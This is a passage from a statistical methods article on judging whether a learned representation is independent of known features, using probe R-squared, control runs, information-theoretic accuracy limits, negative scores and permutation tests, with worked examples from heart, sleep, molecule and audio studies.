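| Rule | Seven features, one at 0.45 | Eight features, one at 0.20 | Eight independent features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −0.013 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Equal weights after clipping | 0.064 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| Median | −0.09 | −0.008 | 0 |
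| Maximum | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Only the maximum clearly separates both dependent cases from the independent one. After clipping, the eight-feature example is just 0.01 above the independent case.

### Weighted averages

Researchers disagree about whether every output should count equally. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026), a physics paper, argues for weighting each output's R-squared by the output's variance, because only this weighting preserves the usual meaning of R-squared as a share of the total variance. *Exploiting random projections and sparsity with random forests and gradient boosting methods* (2017) explains that this weighted average equals one minus the ratio of the outputs' total squared error to their total variance. *MGKDB* (2026), which describes a database of simulations for fusion research, instead gives every output equal weight. scikit-learn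 offers both options and uses equal weights by default.

Weighting by variance is a poor choice when the known features have different units. In the earlier example of two RR features, the median interval in milliseconds had a variance 250,000 times that of the share of intervals that change by more than 50 milliseconds. If the median scores 0 and the share scores 0.9, the weighted average is practically 0. If the researcher records the median in seconds instead, its standard deviation is 0.1, compared with 0.2 for the share, and the weighted average rises to 0.72 even though the representation is the same. Dividing every feature by its standard deviation stops the choice of units from affecting the average, but it also makes all the weights equal.

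Weights can also reflect how useful each feature is. In *Routing Without Embeddings*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose which of several language models should answer a query. They defined 128 features with regular expressions (text search patterns), such as one that matches any digit. They trained probes to predict these features from embeddings, the learned representations that language models compute from a query, and scored the probes against the test mean. In their main result, they weighted each feature by its importance in a tree-based model fitted to the training data, but they also reported the unweighted average and the median.

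| Encoder and probe | Weighted by importance | Equal weights | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, ridge | 0.612 | 0.507 | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, neural network | 0.820 | 0.734 | 0.823 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ridge | 0.751 | 0.632 | 0.743 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, neural network | 0.848 | 0.761 | 0.852 |

The plain average is about 0.1 below the other two in every row, which suggests that a minority of features were much harder to predict than the rest. All three averages support the main conclusion that, with a neural network as the probe, the 72B encoder scores only slightly higher than the small one, despite being about 147 times larger.

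Weighting by importance suits Lu and colleagues' question of whether small encoders already capture the properties that matter for choosing a model. It would be risky in a test of independence. If 100 of the 128 features together carried 1% of the weight, they could all score 0.9 and add only 0.009 to the weighted average. Equal weights also have a problem, because the list contains repeats. Three of the 128 patterns are identical and count digits, so a plain average counts their score three times.

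### Scores for families of features

An overall average can hide more when the list of known features is longer. In *Beyond task performance*, Nolasco, Cauzinille and colleagues (2026) tested what six pretrained audio models represent about sounds, using about 34,000 recordings of dogs, bats, birds, marine mammals, mosquitoes and human speech. Their known features were 88 acoustic measurements from a standard set designed for speech, in seven groups of unequal size. For example, 17 features describe the shape of the spectrum, 11 loudness, 10 pitch and 6 timing.

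The probes recovered loudness features far better than pitch features, with an R-squared of 0.76 against 0.33. An average over these 21 features would be about 0.56, which describes neither group well. The difference matters because pitch was among the features that best distinguished bird species and individual dogs. Scores for the same model also varied a lot between animal groups, so an average over animals can mislead in the same way.

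In a test of independence, averaging R-squared over all features could hide a small group that is predictable from the representation. If the six timing features scored 0.33 and the other 82 scored −0.025, the average over all 88 would be −0.001. Averaging each group separately would show the problem.

A group of features can also score low because the features were measured unreliably. Nolasco and colleagues warn that the software may have measured pitch unreliably in animal sounds, so some of the models may represent pitch better than the scores suggest. If 40% of the variance in the measured pitch were random error unrelated to g, even a perfect representation of the true pitch could not score above 0.6. The score would be correct for the measured pitch, but a researcher who concluded from it that g is independent of pitch might be wrong.

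### What to report

A good report gives the score of every known feature, the maximum score and the name of its feature, and the equally weighted average. In scikit-learn, the option `raw_values` returns the individual scores. These should be unclipped, because a strongly negative score may be caused by an offset or a few extreme predictions that are worth investigating. If there are many features, the table of scores can go in an appendix, as long as the main text gives the average and maximum for each family of features.

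The report should also state whether SST uses the training mean or the test mean, how many test recordings there were, and how constant features were handled. For the seven-feature example, the summary might read, "average −0.013 with equal weights and no clipping; maximum 0.45, for the median RR interval; training mean; 1,000 test recordings". Publishing the held-out predictions alongside the true values is even better, because readers can compute the correlations and apply any other rule.

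## Choosing the baseline and the control runs

An average R-squared of 0.02 could mean that the penalty worked, that the encoder never contained the known features, or that the probe was too weak to find them. To tell these apart, the researcher reruns the test, changing one part at a time.

| Change to the test | Expected score | What a different score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| g from a baseline model without the penalty | Clearly above 0 | The penalty had little to remove, or the probe cannot find it |
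| The raw input instead of g | Close to 1 | The probe fails even where the features are certainly present |
| g with a planted dependence | Near the planted size | The probe overlooks dependence of that size |
| Known features shuffled among recordings | 0 or slightly below | Test data have leaked into training, or the score rewards something other than g |
| Random numbers instead of known features | 0 or slightly below | The probe or the score rewards noise |
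| g from an encoder with random weights | Between 0 and the baseline | If it equals the baseline, training did not teach the encoder the features |
| The label alone instead of g | Below the baseline | If it equals the baseline, g may contain nothing about the features beyond the label |

### How much the baseline leaves to remove

In the 2020 study, the baseline model scored 0.72 on the frequency bands of the sleep recordings, but only 0.10 on the P-wave features of the heart recordings. If each penalty had removed only four fifths of what the probe could find, the sleep score would have fallen to 0.14, which is clearly too high to indicate independence. The P-wave score would have fallen to 0.02, about the same as the score Beer and colleagues accepted as independence from the RR features.

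Random error also matters more when the baseline is low. If each average score has a standard error of 0.04, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 0.057. A fall from 0.72 to zero is almost 13 of these standard errors, while a fall from 0.10 to zero is less than two.

If the baseline for a feature is low, it is best to try raising it with a stronger probe or more data before training any penalised encoder. If it stays low, the test can't show whether the penalty removes that feature.

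The baseline should differ from the penalised model only in the penalty. Beer and colleagues describe their baseline as the same architecture with λ = 0, but they say in the caption of their results table that it also had no access to the known features. The caption is probably right, because the baseline reached only 89.8% accuracy on the heart recordings, while a small network given only the RR features reached 93.9%. If so, the penalised networks differed from the baseline in both the penalty and their access to the features. Joining f to g already discourages copying, so it may account for part of the fall from 0.51 to 0.018. A baseline with the features joined and λ = 0 would separate the two effects.

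### Whether the probe could have succeeded

A formula computes the known features from the raw input, so a perfect probe given that input would score 1 on all of them. A real probe scores lower, and the shortfall shows how hard the features are to learn from the available data.

For this comparison, it makes more sense to train a network with the encoder's own architecture to predict f directly than to use the small networks that work well on g. A heart recording in the 2020 study was a list of 5,400 numbers with beats in different places each time, and a plain network would need many examples to learn to find the beats. If the network with the encoder's architecture scored 0.8 on the P-wave features, that would mean the baseline encoder had discarded most of the detail. A score of 0.1 would mean that the features are hard to predict by any route, so we could learn little from a score near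 zero after the penalty.

Another option is a positive control, a representation built from the known features. Chen (2026), in *Self-supervised behavior encoders rarely beat a training-free baseline*, used one to study encoders that represent the movements of mice, flies and people. Chen took hand-written measurements such as each animal's speed, summarised them over windows of different lengths and compressed the result to the size of an encoder's representation. Chen then used ridge probes to recover the original measurements. The table gives the held-out R-squared for measurements of motion. The middle column is for a similar summary computed from the tracked positions and velocities of body parts.

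| Data | hBehaveMAE, a trained encoder | Summary of positions and velocities | Summary of the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of mice | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Groups of three mice | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Simulated basketball player | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| People, from motion capture | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Even when the representation is built from the measurements themselves, ridge regression recovers only about 0.7 of the variance in three of the four datasets. The encoder's 0.26 for pairs of mice is therefore better compared with the 0.72 recovered this way than with 1.

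A planted dependence tests the probe on g itself. For a known feature f, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the steps are:

1. Choose the size of the dependence, ρ, for example 0.05.
2. Draw a random number e for each recording, with mean 0 and variance 1, and compute z = √ρ × f + √(1 − ρ) × e.
3. Add z to the list of numbers in g, then apply a random rotation to the whole list so that z is spread over all of them.
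4. Tune, train and score the probe exactly as in the real test.

If g was independent of f before the planting and f is normally distributed, the best possible score is now ρ. A real probe will usually score lower. Under the assumptions of the earlier table on training data, ridge with 1,000 examples scores about 0.005 when the best possible score is 0.05. A score of zero on the real g would therefore not rule out a dependence with a best possible score of 0.05. The researcher can plant dependences of several sizes to find the smallest one that the probe reliably detects, and report that size with the claim of independence.

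Planting z only tests whether a probe can detect a linear relation. To test a nonlinear probe, the researcher can instead plant two numbers: a coin flip of +1 or −1, and z multiplied by that flip. Neither number is correlated with f, but their product is z.

### What the probe finds when there is nothing to find

To shuffle the features, the researcher gives each recording all the known features of another recording, then retrains the probe. This keeps each feature's distribution and the relations among features, but breaks their link to g. Any score clearly above zero, such as the 0.359 that Steier's boosted trees reached on shuffled molecules, is a warning.

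Shuffling features between individual recordings can miss a leak between the training and test sets. Suppose each person has ten recordings, and the split wrongly puts some in the training set and some in the test set. After this shuffle, a person's recordings no longer have similar features, so recognising the person does not help the probe, and it scores about zero. If the researcher instead gives each person all the features of one other person, a probe that recognises people can still predict the features, and the positive score reveals the bad split. Copies of a recording should also stay together in the shuffle.

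Random numbers are a weaker control because they lack the rare values, extreme values and correlations of real features. In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) found a large difference between the two when studying word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. Other researchers had trained probes to predict properties that people associate with words, such as that a raven is a bird, and concluded from the probes' success that the embeddings contain this knowledge.

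Herasimchyk and colleagues repeated the test on 768-number embeddings from the language model BERT, using three collections of word properties. The McRae and Buchanan collections list each word's properties. For these, they used the F1 score, which combines the share of the top ten predictions that are correct with the share of the word's true properties that appear in those ten. The Binder collection rates each word on scales such as taste and brightness, so they scored those predictions by rank correlation.

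| What the probe had to predict | McRae (F1) | Buchanan (F1) | Binder (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real properties | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Random properties, as many per word as before | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Random numbers throughout | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Difference in length between the word and the property's name | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Real properties, predicted from themselves | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

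A control that used only random numbers would have made the method look sound. The random properties in the second row scored far better, although the embeddings could not contain them. The meaningless length differences scored almost as well as the real Binder ratings. The last row shows that the method could not do much better than 0.25 on McRae even with perfect information.

The score on length differences is probably high because a probe can do well without using the embedding. A scale with a very long name differs in length from almost every word, so nearly the same ranking of scales fits every word. Held-out R-squared, computed separately for each feature, avoids this problem because it compares the probe with the feature's mean, but other scores may not.

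Herasimchyk and colleagues also replaced each word's categories in the McRae collection with random ones, so that a raven might become a fruit or a building. F1 fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, which shows that an overall score can change little even when a whole family of features is lost.

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?*, the May 2026 audit, made both controls part of its criterion. For each of the 63 features, it took the best validation R-squared from a model's 12 layers. The feature counted as encoded if this score was at least 0.04 and exceeded the scores for shuffled features and for normally distributed random numbers by at least 0.01. The best layer also had to beat the second-best by 0.002. If a feature consisted of several columns, no single column could account for more than 90% of the total score. Of the 945 combinations, 847 met this criterion.

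These rules make sense for showing that a feature is present, but failing them is not evidence of independence. If two neighbouring layers both gave an R-squared of 0.6, the feature would fail the rules because neither layer scored higher than the other. A claim of independence needs an upper limit on the dependence, such as the smallest planted dependence that the probe can detect.

### What training contributed

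The outputs of an encoder with random weights usually still depend on the known features, because the encoder computes them from the same recording. For example, a strong signal tends to produce larger outputs than a weak one, whatever the weights are. If a probe predicts the known features equally well from the random encoder and from the trained baseline, the baseline did not learn those features in training.

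Neither of the EEG audit's two controls used random weights. The audit's 847 successes show that the features can be recovered from the models, but an untrained network of the same design might have passed many of the same tests.

Chen made this comparison, but with scores for recognising behaviour instead of R-squared for known features. BAMS is an encoder trained to predict future movements. On videos of pairs of mice, a linear classifier scored 55 to 57 out of 100 with the trained version and 46 to 50 with random weights. A stronger classifier, which also took input from one second back and one second ahead, scored 83 with the trained version and 84 with random weights. It could compute most of what training had added from the output of the untrained encoder. For hBehaveMAE, training still raised the score with this classifier, from 65.8 to 79.7.

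The random-weight comparison should use the same probe as the main test, and ideally a linear probe as well. With a very strong probe, the trained and random-weight encoders may both score so well that the scores no longer show the effect of training.

A simple summary that requires no neural network is another useful baseline, because recovering known features from a trained encoder is less impressive if they can be recovered equally well from a few averages. Chen compared seven encoders on five datasets with the summary of positions and velocities described above. With a linear classifier and all the labels, the summary beat hBehaveMAE on all four datasets where Chen tested that encoder. HiDRA was the only encoder to beat the summary, by 83.2 to 79.7 on the pairs of mice it was designed for.

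### What the label alone predicts

An encoder trained to predict the label will contain information about anything related to the label. To see how much this contributes, the researcher can predict each known feature from the label alone. With two classes, the best prediction is the feature's average in each class, and the score is

R² = q(1 − q) × (difference between the class averages)² / (total variance of the feature)

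where q is the share of one class. Suppose the standard deviation of the RR intervals averages 150 milliseconds in atrial fibrillation and 50 in other recordings, and varies with a standard deviation of 50 within each class. If the classes are equally common, the label alone scores 0.25 × 10,000 / 5,000 = 0.5.

A representation containing only a guess at the diagnosis, correct 94% of the time in both classes, would then score about 0.39 on this feature. Much of the baseline model's average of 0.51 for the RR features may therefore come from the diagnosis itself. Beer and colleagues do not report a score for the label alone, so it is unclear how much detail about the RR intervals their baseline had learned. Comparing a probe given both g and the label with a probe given only the label would show how much.

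### Why the label must still be predictable from g

An encoder that outputs 512 zeros for every recording passes the test, and so does one that outputs random noise. In *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020) place every representation on a plane, with information about the label on one axis and information about the unwanted attribute on the other. For numerical attributes, the second axis is Var(E[f | g]), the numerator of the best possible R-squared. A constant representation is at the corner where both are zero. An ideal representation would have all the information about the label and none about the attribute, but they point out that this may be impossible if the label and the attribute are related.

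To rule out an empty g, the researcher should compare the accuracy of predicting the label from g alone with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. About 80% of the segments in the 2020 sleep data were not REM sleep, so on data with that mix, always answering "not REM" would be about 80% accurate without using any information from g.

### How much two predictors of the same label must share

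The relation between f and the label limits how well an independent g can do. Let H(y) be the uncertainty about the label in bits, which is 1 bit for two equally common classes. The limit follows in three steps:

1. What g tells us about the label cannot exceed what it tells us about the label and the known features together, so I(g;y) ≤ I(g;f,y).
2. The right-hand side equals I(f;g) + I(g;y | f), where the last term is what g adds about the label once f is known.
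3. That addition cannot exceed the uncertainty that f leaves, which is H(y | f) = H(y) − I(f;y).

Together, these give

I(f;g) ≥ I(f;y) + I(g;y) − H(y)

If f and g each contain more than half of the information needed to determine the label, they must share some of it. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (Zamani, Changizi and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent inequality to bound how useful a fair representation can be.

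If a classifier is right with probability a and the two classes are equally common, its input contains at least 1 − h(a) bits of information about the label, where h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a). The heart study's published accuracies can be substituted for a in this formula.

- The RR and P-wave features together predicted the label with 95.5% accuracy, so I(f;y) is at least 0.735 bits.
- The baseline representation predicted it with 94% accuracy, so I(g;y) is at least 0.673 bits.
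- I(f;g) is therefore at least 0.735 + 0.673 − 1, or about 0.41 bits.

If g is independent of f, it can contain at most 1 − 0.735 = 0.265 bits about the label, which limits its accuracy to about 79%.

This calculation is ours, not the 2020 study's. It assumes that the classes are equally common and that both accuracies hold in the same population, without sampling error. If copies of the same recording were in both the training and test sets, both accuracies could be too high. The 94% is also higher than the baseline network's own accuracy of 89.8%. With 89.8%, the shared information is at least 0.26 bits. The limit of 79% depends only on the accuracy of the known features.

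### A tighter limit on accuracy

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a limit that is much stricter here. If a prediction is independent of which of two groups a person belongs to, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' true rates of the label.

Hiding a feature from a representation can make a network's predictions less accurate, as an experiment with census data on 45,222 adults shows. The label was an income of at least $50,000, which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had. The network was trained with an adversary to hide sex from its representation. At the strongest setting, the difference between the rates predicted for men and women fell from 0.189 to 0.028, while the overall error rose from 15.7% to 20.1%.

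To apply the theorem to the heart recordings, we split them into two groups: those that the known features classify as atrial fibrillation and those that they don't. If the groups are equally large and classifying by the features is correct 95.5% of the time, the true rates of atrial fibrillation in the two groups differ by 0.91. An independent g must then have an average error of at least 45.5%, so its accuracy is at most 54.5%.

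A simpler argument gives the same number. If the guess made from the features is evenly split, a prediction independent of it agrees with it exactly half the time. The guess is wrong in 4.5% of recordings, so the prediction can be right in at most 50% + 4.5% = 54.5% of them. With an uneven split, the limit could be somewhat higher, but not above 59%.

| Known features | Accuracy of the features | Limit for an independent g | Accuracy of the penalised g |
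|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 93.9% | 56.1% | 57% |
| P-wave | 87.3% | 62.7% | 58% |
| Both | 95.5% | 54.5% | 52% |

The penalised representations are all below or very close to their limits, which supports the claim that the penalties worked. If g had predicted atrial fibrillation with 80% accuracy, it could not have been independent of the RR features, even if the probe for f had found no dependence.

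But the table also weakens one of the study's conclusions. Beer and colleagues took the fall from 94% to 52% as evidence that the network had been rediscovering known features. Any representation would show the same fall, including one that reached the diagnosis in a new way. Suppose a network had found a new sign of atrial fibrillation that was never wrong. The known features agree with the diagnosis 95.5% of the time, so they would agree with the new sign equally often, and the penalty would have to remove it.

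At the limit of 54.5%, g could determine the diagnosis in 9% of recordings and carry no information about it in the rest. That is 0.09 bits of information, which matches a stricter bound that Zamani and colleagues give for exact independence. They also construct a case in which exact independence leaves no information about the label, so they study representations that may share a small, fixed amount of information with the unwanted attribute.

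The same reasoning casts doubt on the sleep result. The frequency bands were 69.5% accurate on balanced labels, so an independent g could reach at most 80.5% on those labels. The reported accuracy from g alone was 90.3%, but this was probably measured on the natural mix of sleep stages, where the limit is between 87% and 93%, depending on how the bands' errors are divided between REM and other sleep. The baseline representation reached 90.5%. To reach 90.3% while independent of the bands, the penalised representation would have had to make the errors that independence requires and avoid most of the baseline's errors. This is possible, but it is more likely that g still depended on the frequency bands in new recordings.

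## Reading scores near zero and below zero

For three of the four penalised encoders in the 2020 study, the average R-squared was negative: −0.082, −0.007 and −0.037. Beer and colleagues note that the probe sometimes did worse than predicting the mean, and take this as a sign that the penalty worked. But a negative score only measures how badly the probe predicted. A score of −0.082 isn't better evidence of independence than −0.007, and a probe can score below zero even when g clearly depends on f.

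### What a negative score contains

The earlier formula for a probe's squared error means that, with unlimited test data from a single population, a probe that predicts h(g) scores

R² = (best possible R²) − E[(E[f | g] − h(g))²] / Var(f)

The first term is never negative, so a negative score comes from the second term, the probe's error. A score of −0.3 could come from an independent representation (0 − 0.3) or from a strongly dependent one with a bad probe (0.5 − 0.8).

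*From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) further divides this error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the truth and the probe's average prediction over many possible training sets. Variance is how much the predictions change from one training set to another. When f is independent of g, a least-squares probe has no bias, so all of its error is variance.

### The score to expect when there is nothing to find

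A linear probe fits noise in its training data. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives an example where the inputs and the target are independent. With half as many input variables as examples, the typical training R-squared is about 0.5, and with a twentieth as many it is about 0.05. The accidental patterns are absent from new data, but the probe's predictions still depend on them, so they are worse than predicting the mean and R-squared falls below zero.

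The expected loss of an ordinary least squares probe has an exact formula if f has variance σ² and is independent of g, and the probe has an intercept and is trained on n examples with p normally distributed inputs.

1. The best weights are all zero. Least squares gives each input a small weight anyway, because each has some chance correlation with f in the training data.
2. On a new example, these weights add an expected squared error of (1 + 1/n) × σ² × p/(n − p − 2).
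3. Predicting the training mean has an expected squared error of (1 + 1/n) × σ². The probe's error is the sum of this and the amount in step 2.
4. Dividing the probe's error by the mean's error and subtracting the result from 1 gives

expected score = −p/(n − p − 2)

In *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) derive the version without an intercept, which has n − p − 1 in the denominator. They trace the result to Charles Stein in 1960 and others. It does not depend on correlations among the inputs, and for large n and p it also holds approximately for many inputs that are not normally distributed. In *Estimation of the Squared Cross-Validity Coefficient*, Kennedy used simulations to compare ways of estimating how well a fitted regression predicts new samples, and found that a formula from Stein's 1960 work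 did as well as cross-validation or better.

For the heart study, with p = 512 and n = 5,937 (70% of the recordings), the expected score is −512/5,423 = −0.094. With only 1,000 training examples it is −1.05.

As the number of examples falls toward the number of inputs, here 512, the expected score drops steeply, reaching about −6 with 600 examples. With fewer examples than inputs, least squares can fit the training data perfectly in many ways, and software usually picks the solution with the smallest weights. The expected score then rises back toward zero as the number of examples falls further. If the inputs are unrelated to each other and have equal variance, it is about −1.4 with 300 examples and −0.24 with 100. A score of −0.24 from 100 examples is therefore no closer to a useful result than −1.05 from 1,000.

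### Dependence behind a negative score

Now suppose that the best linear probe would score r with unlimited training data. The same argument gives

expected score = 1 − (1 − r)(n − 2)/(n − p − 2)

The average score is zero when the linear dependence r equals p/(n − 2). For the 5,937 heart recordings, this threshold is about 0.086, so any weaker linear dependence gives a negative score on average.

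| Training examples | Expected score, independent | Expected score, r = 0.05 | Value of r that gives a score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.05 | −0.95 | 0.51 |
| 2,000 | −0.34 | −0.28 | 0.26 |
| 5,937 | −0.094 | −0.040 | 0.086 |
| 20,000 | −0.026 | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| 93,679 | −0.005 | 0.045 | 0.005 |

With 1,000 examples, a score of zero would be strong evidence of dependence, since an independent representation would average −1.05. When a dependent representation scores near or below zero, the correlation between predictions and true values often still shows the dependence. For example, with the same number of examples and r = 0.36, the expected score is −0.31, but the predictions have a correlation of about 0.35 with the feature.

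The formula also changes the order of the heart results from most to least worrying. If the probes had been least-squares models trained on 5,937 recordings, the score of −0.082 for the P-wave features would correspond to a true R-squared of about 0.01, and the score of 0.018 for the RR features to about 0.10. The probes were neural networks, so these figures give only the scale of the effect, but they still show why a score of 0.018 needs to be compared with the same probe's score on noise.

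The last row of the table has as many examples as the training half of the sleep data. Least squares would average −0.005 with that many examples, and the reported sleep score is well below that, at −0.037. One explanation is that a network with about 83,000 weights fits more noise. A least-squares probe would need about 3,300 inputs to average −0.037 on this many examples, and a network of this size could plausibly overfit as much as that probe would. Another possible explanation is that the probe reused the encoder's training data. The score is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

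### Shrinkage and early stopping

Ridge regression shrinks the weights, which moves the score on noise towards zero. Multiplying all the least-squares weights by 0.1 roughly imitates this. With 1,000 examples and an independent g, it raises the expected score from −1.05 to −0.01, because the added error depends on the square of the weights. If r is 0.36, it raises the expected score from −0.31 to 0.06. Shrinkage therefore makes a positive score easier to get when there is a real relation, but it also limits all possible scores to a narrow range near zero.

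When Steier shuffled the 1,008-number ANI-2x representation among the molecules, ridge regression scored −0.003. With 1,600 training molecules per probe, least squares would have averaged about −1.7 if all 1,008 numbers varied across molecules. Always predicting the training mean would average −0.003 in this design, so tuning the ridge penalty had probably shrunk the weights almost to zero.

Even adding pure noise to the inputs can shrink the fitted weights. *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023) adds columns of random numbers to 15 economic predictors. The out-of-sample R-squared is strongly negative when the total number of inputs is near the sample size. It levels off once there are roughly 50 times as many inputs as observations, because the weights are then spread thinly over thousands of useless columns.

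Early stopping works much like ridge. A network usually starts with small weights, so its first predictions vary little. It tends to learn the strongest patterns first and the accidental details later. If the representation contains no information about the feature, training that stops when the validation error stops falling will end almost immediately, with predictions close to the mean. Beer and colleagues trained every probe for 40 passes through the data, which doesn't prevent overfitting if 40 is too many.

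No simple formula gives the expected score on noise for a tuned ridge probe, boosted trees or a network. Patil and colleagues suggest measuring it by training the model on pure noise and finding how many inputs a least-squares regression would need to overfit equally badly. For a test of independence, the score on noise is enough.

### Other causes of a negative score

A shifted mean, as in the earlier hospital example, always lowers a score measured against the test mean, but a change in the relation between g and f can move the score in either direction. For example, suppose f = 0.6g + 0.8e in the training population, where g and e are unrelated and have variance 1. The probe learns to predict 0.6g.

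| Test population | Score |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.36 |
| f unrelated to g, with variance 1 | −0.36 |
| Relation reversed, f = −0.6g + 0.8e | −1.08 |
| Same relation, g varies twice as much | 0.69 |
| Same relation, g varies half as much | 0.12 |

The lowest score in this table comes from a population where g depends on f as strongly as it did in training.

The same prediction error lowers the score more when the test data vary less. Suppose a probe's predictions of heart rate have a standard deviation of 6 beats per minute, but the test patients are all resting and their true rates have a standard deviation of only 4. If the predictions are uncorrelated with the true rates, the score is 1 − (16 + 36)/16 = −2.25. The same predictions would score −0.36 if the true rates had a standard deviation of 10.

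A single extreme prediction can have a similar effect. With 1,000 test recordings, one prediction that is wrong by 40 standard deviations lowers the score by 1.6. This can happen when a recording has an unusual g and a linear probe extrapolates far beyond its training data. Plotting the predictions against the true values usually shows whether a low score comes from one recording or from all of them.

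### Removing features from the whole sample

Some researchers remove a known feature from g before they split the data, using the same regression and subtraction as in the molecule study. This procedure itself lowers the probe's score, so a score far below zero is not proof that g is independent of the feature.

After the subtraction, every number in g has exactly zero covariance with f over the whole sample, so the contributions of the training and test recordings to that covariance must cancel. If a number in g rises with f among the training recordings, it must fall with f among the test recordings. The probe is therefore tested on recordings where the relation it learned is reversed.

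Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, found this problem in brain scans of 217 people. They wanted to predict each person's sex from local brain structure without relying on overall brain size, which had a correlation of about 0.6 with sex. When they removed the effect of brain size using data from all the participants, performance fell below chance in every analysis of white matter and some analyses of grey matter.

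They then simulated data with no real signal, where accuracy should have been 50%. Accuracy fell as the number of inputs and the correlation between the unwanted variable and the target increased. With perfect correlation and 1,000 inputs, it was 0%. In a related simulation, accuracy had a correlation of −0.93 with a measure of how far the relations differed between the training and test data.

Fitting the removal on the training part of each split and applying it unchanged to the test part fixed the problem. Accuracy on the simulated data returned to 50%, and performance on the brain scans rose back above chance. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* uses this procedure in a more recent brain-imaging analysis.

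In five-fold cross-validation, whole-sample removal makes the expected score on noise about 1.8 times as negative for a least-squares probe with few inputs relative to n. The ratio is larger when the probe has many inputs.

Snoek and colleagues tested another common remedy, dropping participants until brain size was no longer correlated with sex. This errs in the opposite direction, as performance often went up when it should have gone down. In a simulated example, the classifier had been wrong about 75% of the dropped cases but only 20% of the remaining ones, so the procedure had mostly removed difficult cases. Dropping recordings this way before running a probe could make g look more dependent on f than it is.

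### Whether this explains the −0.792 in the molecule study

Steier removed composition from the representations of all 2,000 molecules before cross-validation, so the same problem could have affected the results. For ANI-2x, ridge predicted the energy gap with an R-squared of 0.804 before the removal and −0.792 after it. Steier attributes this drop to ANI-2x mixing composition and geometry so thoroughly that a linear method can't separate them. A neural network still predicted the gap with an R-squared of 0.784 after the removal, which shows that the representation still contained information about it.

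A score of −0.792 suggests that the probe learned something from the training molecules that was wrong for the test molecules. Mixing alone doesn't explain a score this low, since a tuned ridge probe can always shrink its weights and score about zero. Fitting noise is also an unlikely explanation, because ridge scored −0.003 on the shuffled representations. Repeating the cross-validation with 30 different random splits gave almost the same result each time, so one unlucky split doesn't explain the score either.

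Whole-sample removal could produce this pattern. Composition alone predicted the gap with an R-squared of 0.283. If Steier left the gap unchanged, the relation between the edited representation and the part of the gap that composition predicts had to reverse between training and test. For an unshrunk linear probe with 1,008 normally distributed inputs, the expected score on a target that consists only of composition is about −4.5. Even if the probe predicted the rest of the gap perfectly, its score would be about 1 − 0.283 × 5.5 = −0.56.

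Two results count against this explanation. First, ridge scored almost zero on average atomic mass, which depends only on composition and so should show the reversal most clearly. This may be because the tuning chose heavy shrinkage for a target with nothing to learn and light shrinkage for the gap. The second result is harder to explain away, because MACE scored 0.782 on the gap after the removal. If composition had been removed from the representation but not from the gap, no linear probe could have scored above 1 − 0.283 = 0.717. Steier may therefore have removed composition from the gap as well, in which case the reversal would mostly disappear.

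Whole-sample removal may have contributed to the −0.792, but this is an inference from the published numbers, and the evidence is mixed. In a separate experiment with 1,500 training molecules, Steier found that ridge scored 0.307 on the same kind of edited representation. Steier calls that result sensitive to the protocol. Summing the atoms' representations instead of averaging them also raised the score, to 0.490. Fitting the removal separately inside each training part would show how much of the −0.792 remains.

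### A decision procedure

A researcher interpreting a score near zero needs to know what the same probe would score on features independent of the representation, and how much dependence the result can rule out.

Before seeing any scores, the researcher chooses the largest R-squared that would be negligible for the intended use. With a limit of 0.02, for example, the best predictions could have a correlation of up to about 0.14 with the feature. *Can we disregard the whole model* (2019) describes a formal test for linear regression, called a non-inferiority test. The test assumes that R-squared is at least as large as the limit and rejects that assumption only if the evidence against it is strong enough. *A non-inferiority test for R-squared with random regressors* (2020) extends the test to inputs that vary from sample to sample, as the numbers in g do, and stresses that the limit must be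 set before looking at the data.

**2. Refit the probe on permuted features.** The researcher repeats the shuffling control 999 times, tuning the probe afresh each time. The scores form a null distribution, the range to expect if f and g are independent. The p-value is

(1 + number of permuted scores at least as high as the real one) / 1,000

Suppose a least-squares probe is trained on 5,937 recordings and tested on 1,272, and scores −0.040. The permuted scores would average −0.094, with a standard deviation of about 0.018. Only about 2 in 1,000 would be as high as −0.040, so this negative score is good evidence of dependence.

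Every step that used f has to be repeated with the permuted features, including any removal of f from g. If the probe's data are new to the encoder, the encoder is a fixed function and doesn't need to be retrained. If the probe is a network that is slow to train, training it once and shuffling only the test features takes less compute. This tests whether the probe's predictions are related to f, but it doesn't show what the probe would have learned from noise.

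**3. Shuffling grouped or drifting data.** An ordinary shuffle is valid only if any recording could have had any other recording's features. If each person has several recordings, the shuffle should swap features between people and keep each person's set together, as in the earlier control for leaks. If the signals drift slowly, shifting one series in time is safer.

Shuffling only within hospitals tests for a narrower kind of dependence. Suppose g contains the type of recording device, and both device type and heart rate differ between hospitals. Shuffling across all hospitals will correctly show that g depends on heart rate, but shuffling within each hospital keeps the differences between hospitals in the null distribution, so it tests only for dependence beyond them. Similarly, shuffling within each class of the label tests whether g contains anything about f that the label does not. Neither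 within-group test can support a claim that g and f are independent in the whole population.

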